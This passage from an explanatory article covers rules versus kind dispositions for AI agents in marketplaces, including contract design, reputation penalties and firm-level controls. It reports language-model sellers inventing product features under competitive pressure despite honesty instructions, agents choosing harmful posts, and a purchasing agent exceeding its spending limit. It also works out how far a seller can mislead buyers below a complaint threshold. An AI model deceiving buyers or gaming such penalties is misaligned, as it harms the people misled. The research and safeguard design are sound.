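A contract can work even if nobody sees the seller's action. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains that payments then have to depend on the outcome. Suppose Erlei and Meub's buyers paid a single price p, and only for a solved problem. A seller facing a big problem would earn p − 6 from the right treatment and −2 from the wrong one, so it would choose the right one at any price above 4. At a price of 5, sellers would average 1 and buyers 5. Over-treatment would only raise the seller's costs, and with a single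 price, sellers couldn't overcharge.

This solution lets the buyer cheat instead, by denying that the treatment worked and keeping its money, so somebody has to check the outcome. If success also depends on luck, sellers would sometimes go unpaid for honest work and would charge more to cover the risk.

### Would kind sellers stay kind under competition?

All four sellers in each of Erlei and Meub's markets had the same instructions, so the experiment could not show whether fair sellers would survive among selfish ones. But the fair sellers' prices can be used to estimate how much a seller would gain by cheating. In one-round markets without rules, fair sellers charged about 4 for a small treatment and 8 for a big one, making a profit of 2 on each. A dishonest seller could post the same prices, give every buyer the small treatment and charge 8 for it, making a profit of 6 per buyer.

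With verifiability, the dishonest seller could charge only 4 for a small treatment, so it would earn 2, the same as the honest sellers. Liability alone would still let it overcharge buyers with small problems, for an average profit of 4. Rules can therefore determine whether a kind seller earns less than a selfish one, even if they don't make the selfish one honest.

The longer markets gave results consistent with this. Without verifiability or reputation, fair sellers roughly broke even, while selfish sellers earned 1.31 a round. With verifiability, fair sellers earned 0.85 and selfish sellers 0.54. The fair and selfish sellers were in separate markets, though, and a selfish seller might do better in a market where the others are fair.

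Instructions to be honest may also fail when sellers compete. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four older models write product listings in a competitive marketplace. Although the models were instructed to be honest, they invented product features in 63 to 80% of listings when the prompt put them under competitive pressure. Rewording the instruction did not reliably prevent this. The models invented little when their product differed from their rivals', but much more when several sellers offered the same thing.

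The sellers in Yang and colleagues' marketplace had two conflicting goals, honesty and sales, whereas Erlei and Meub told their fair sellers to care only about fairness. A firm is more likely to give its agent both honesty and sales as goals, so that marketplace is probably closer to real use.

Yang and colleagues also designed a penalty for platforms that cannot check sellers' claims and see only complaints. A seller's reputation falls by

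c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is a threshold that allows for mistaken complaints, and r is the seller's current reputation. The number c sets the overall severity. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less carefully. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

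The penalty alone barely changed how often the models lied. It reduced lying when Yang and colleagues also reminded sellers whose scores had fallen to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what they had changed, without mentioning honesty. With the penalty in place and the reminder kept for later rounds, the share of invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A rule may therefore work only if the agent notices why it is losing money.

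The rule also depends on victims complaining. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and the threshold is 7.5%. If 80% of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead about 3% of its buyers without a penalty. If only 10% of misled buyers complain, it can mislead half of its buyers.

Honesty does not always lose, however. *MemeEconomy* (2026) reports on a tournament in which ten agents competed for karma by choosing what to post. The three agents that chose the least harmful content took the top three places, and nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. Agents chose harmful content 63% of the time after the platform had removed one of their posts, and 35% after a round without a removal. This difference does not prove that removals backfired, because agents that often choose harmful content also have more posts removed.

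A kind disposition is more likely to survive if buyers can recognise it. Erlei and Meub report that, in an earlier experiment by Erlei, fair-minded people could outcompete selfish sellers by delegating to a language model whose goal everyone could see. But *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports that when models acted for both sides in a single round, no trade succeeded without liability, whatever the sellers' goal.

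### What firms and marketplaces can do

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, set out a framework for Australia's industry department. It distinguishes agents under one organisation's control, agents from several organisations that have accepted common rules, and agents that meet strangers on the open internet. Where organisations share rules, the framework recommends several protections against deceptive bargaining:

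- Each firm should require human approval before its agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment.
- The shared agreement should define acceptable conduct, name arbitrators and give both sides time to cancel large deals.
- The marketplace should offer binding commitments, reputation records tied to lasting identities, and ways to prove a claim, such as having enough funds, without revealing the details.

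Reid and colleagues expect voluntary restraint to fail when agents share a limited resource, because less restrained competitors will take more of it. They therefore want the shared rules to enforce limits. Their argument is based on incentives, and the sellers' losses from being kind make it more plausible.

One example shows why even an honest agent needs limits. A firm authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start of the negotiation, so it agrees to a deal above the new limit. A final check before committing would have prevented this, and a cancellation period would have let the firm cancel the deal.

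Reid and colleagues advise firms to treat every unknown agent on the open internet as potentially hostile. A firm can give its agent a narrow task, restrict its tools and limit how much it can lose. It can also have the agent refuse to move a conversation to a channel the firm does not trust.

Cancellation periods help only if the buyer discovers the fraud in time, so they suit faulty goods better than unnecessary treatments. The experiments suggest that deposits and payment on results deserve more trust than reputation alone while models are poor at using records. The buyers that earned $55 instead of $102 had no rule for when to leave a market. A firm can write one into the software around its buying agent, so that the agent leaves when its average result is worse than staying out.

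Some of the necessary infrastructure already exists. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets some bank customers authorise an agent to make purchases. The merchant and the banks can each tell that an agent made the payment. Visa and Stripe have launched similar systems. These systems help establish who authorised a purchase, but not whether the seller described the product honestly or the buyer needed it.

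Reputation systems for agents on the open internet are less mature. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry that would record agents' accuracy, timeliness and incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could manipulate these scores because they would be based on agents' reports about one another.

### Contracts for hidden work and trained cheats

The most direct way to compare rules with dispositions would be to vary both in the same market. Researchers could put two fair sellers and two selfish ones in each of Erlei and Meub's markets, then repeatedly replace the lowest earner with a copy of the highest. They could run the experiment with no rules, with reputation, and with a contract that pays only for solved problems. If fair sellers spread without any rule, dispositions would be enough in that market. If they spread only under the contract, their survival would depend on the rule.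 If selfish sellers took over but stopped cheating under the contract, the rule alone would be preventing the abuse.

Some versions should make the outcome hard to verify, for example by letting an honest treatment fail in 20% of cases or letting buyers lie about the result. This would test contracts without the perfect observation that Tewolde and colleagues assumed. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) makes a start by working out the best contract when an agent secretly chooses which model and how much computing to use. In its simulations, both sides moved towards the predicted behaviour, but they were simple learning algorithms, not language models negotiating with each other. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests language models directly in a team task where effort is costly and hard to observe.

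A second experiment should train an adversary against each rule. The adversary would receive the full text of the rule and be rewarded for its own profit, then practise against ordinary agents until it stopped improving. Researchers would measure how much less its victims got than they could have guaranteed themselves by refusing to deal. Tewolde and colleagues say they have not yet tested purpose-built agents.

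Telling a model to cheat, without training it to, is too weak a test. Yang and colleagues instructed sellers to fabricate just enough to stay below the complaint threshold, but the models misjudged it and lost their reputations. A trained adversary could learn where the threshold is. It might then mislead fewer buyers in each round but continue indefinitely, so the experiment would have to run long enough to measure harm that builds up slowly.
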